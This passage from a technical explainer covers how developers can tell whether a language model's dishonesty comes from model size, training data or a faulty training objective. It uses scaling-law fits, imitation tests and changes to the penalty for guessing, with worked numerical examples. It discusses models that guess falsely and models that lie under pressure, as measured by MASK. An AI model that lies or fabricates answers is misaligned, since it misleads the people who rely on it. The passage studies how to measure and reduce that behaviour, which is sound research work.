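| The loss is faulty | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% |

In the first case, the developer should enlarge the model. In the second, the developer should collect more data. In the third, neither helps, and a larger model may do worse, as in the human simulator example.

Larger models may be more honest because larger networks are easier to train, so an improvement with size does not prove that the small class lacked an honest policy. To check, the developer can train the small model to imitate the large one's answers. If the small model then becomes as honest as the large one on held-out questions, the small class already contained a suitable policy.

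The conclusion also depends on which sizes are tested. Among the Qwen 3 models, larger ones invented less up to 14 billion weights, but the 32-billion model invented more than the 14-billion one. Repeating each training run several times would show whether an increase like this comes from size or from chance variation between runs.

### Fitting a scaling law

With enough models, the developer can fit a formula to the results, such as

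dishonesty rate = E + A / size^a + B / data^b

where E, A, B, a and b are constants estimated from the measurements. The second term is the part that a larger model reduces, and corresponds roughly to approximation error. The third is the part that more data reduces, and corresponds roughly to estimation error. E is what would remain with unlimited size and data. It can include the effects of a faulty loss, missing facts and training that gets stuck.

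Suppose the three terms are 1, 4 and 3 per cent for the current model, giving a dishonesty rate of 8 per cent, and a and b are both 0.5. Quadrupling the size halves the second term and lowers the rate to 6 per cent, while quadrupling the data instead lowers it to 6.5 per cent. Increasing size and data cannot bring the rate below 1 per cent, so a developer who needed 0.5 per cent would have to change something else.

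The fit can separate the two terms only if model size and the amount of training data vary independently. If every model has 20 training tokens per weight and a equals b, the terms shrink at the same rate, and the fit can determine only their sum. A correlation with total training computation, like the one for MASK, also can't separate the effect of model size from that of data.

E is also difficult to estimate. Suppose three models, each four times the size of the one before, have dishonesty rates of 9, 5 and 3 per cent, and were trained on so much data that the third term is negligible. A formula with E at 1 per cent fits these rates exactly, but one with E at zero predicts 9, 5.2 and 3 per cent, which is almost as close. With 500 test questions per model, sampling error alone is about 1 percentage point, so we could not tell from these results whether the dishonesty would eventually disappear.

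The formula also assumes that dishonesty always falls with size, so it can't describe TruthfulQA's early decline and later recovery, or the jump in the largest Qwen 3 model. Fitting the formula to log loss instead would give smoother results, but log loss can improve while false answers increase.

### Varying the penalty for guessing

The last test keeps the model's size and data fixed and changes the penalty for a wrong answer, either in training or in the instructions. AA-Omniscience does not vary the penalty, because its net score always deducts one point for a wrong answer. Nguyen and colleagues changed the strength of internal components rather than the penalty.

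Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, getting 60 right and 40 wrong. The developer then raises the penalty.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models, low penalty | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| Model X, high penalty | 55 | 5 | 40 | 8% |
| Model Y, high penalty | 30 | 20 | 50 | 40% |

X can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and it guessed before because guessing was rewarded. Its class already contains a more honest policy, and a better penalty is enough to produce it. Y just answers less often, dropping right and wrong answers in equal proportion. A developer who looked only at the number of wrong answers would think both models had improved.

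Y's result does not prove that its model class is too small. Y's activations might contain the information even though Y doesn't use it, as in Nguyen and colleagues' models, so the developer should also train a simple classifier on the activations. Training with a higher penalty can also fail because the model never abstains during training.

A penalty for guessing is also the wrong test for the kind of lie that MASK measures, because a lying model already has a belief it could report. The developer can instead vary the reward for giving in to pressure. If the model stops lying when that reward is removed, it was already able to give the honest answer.
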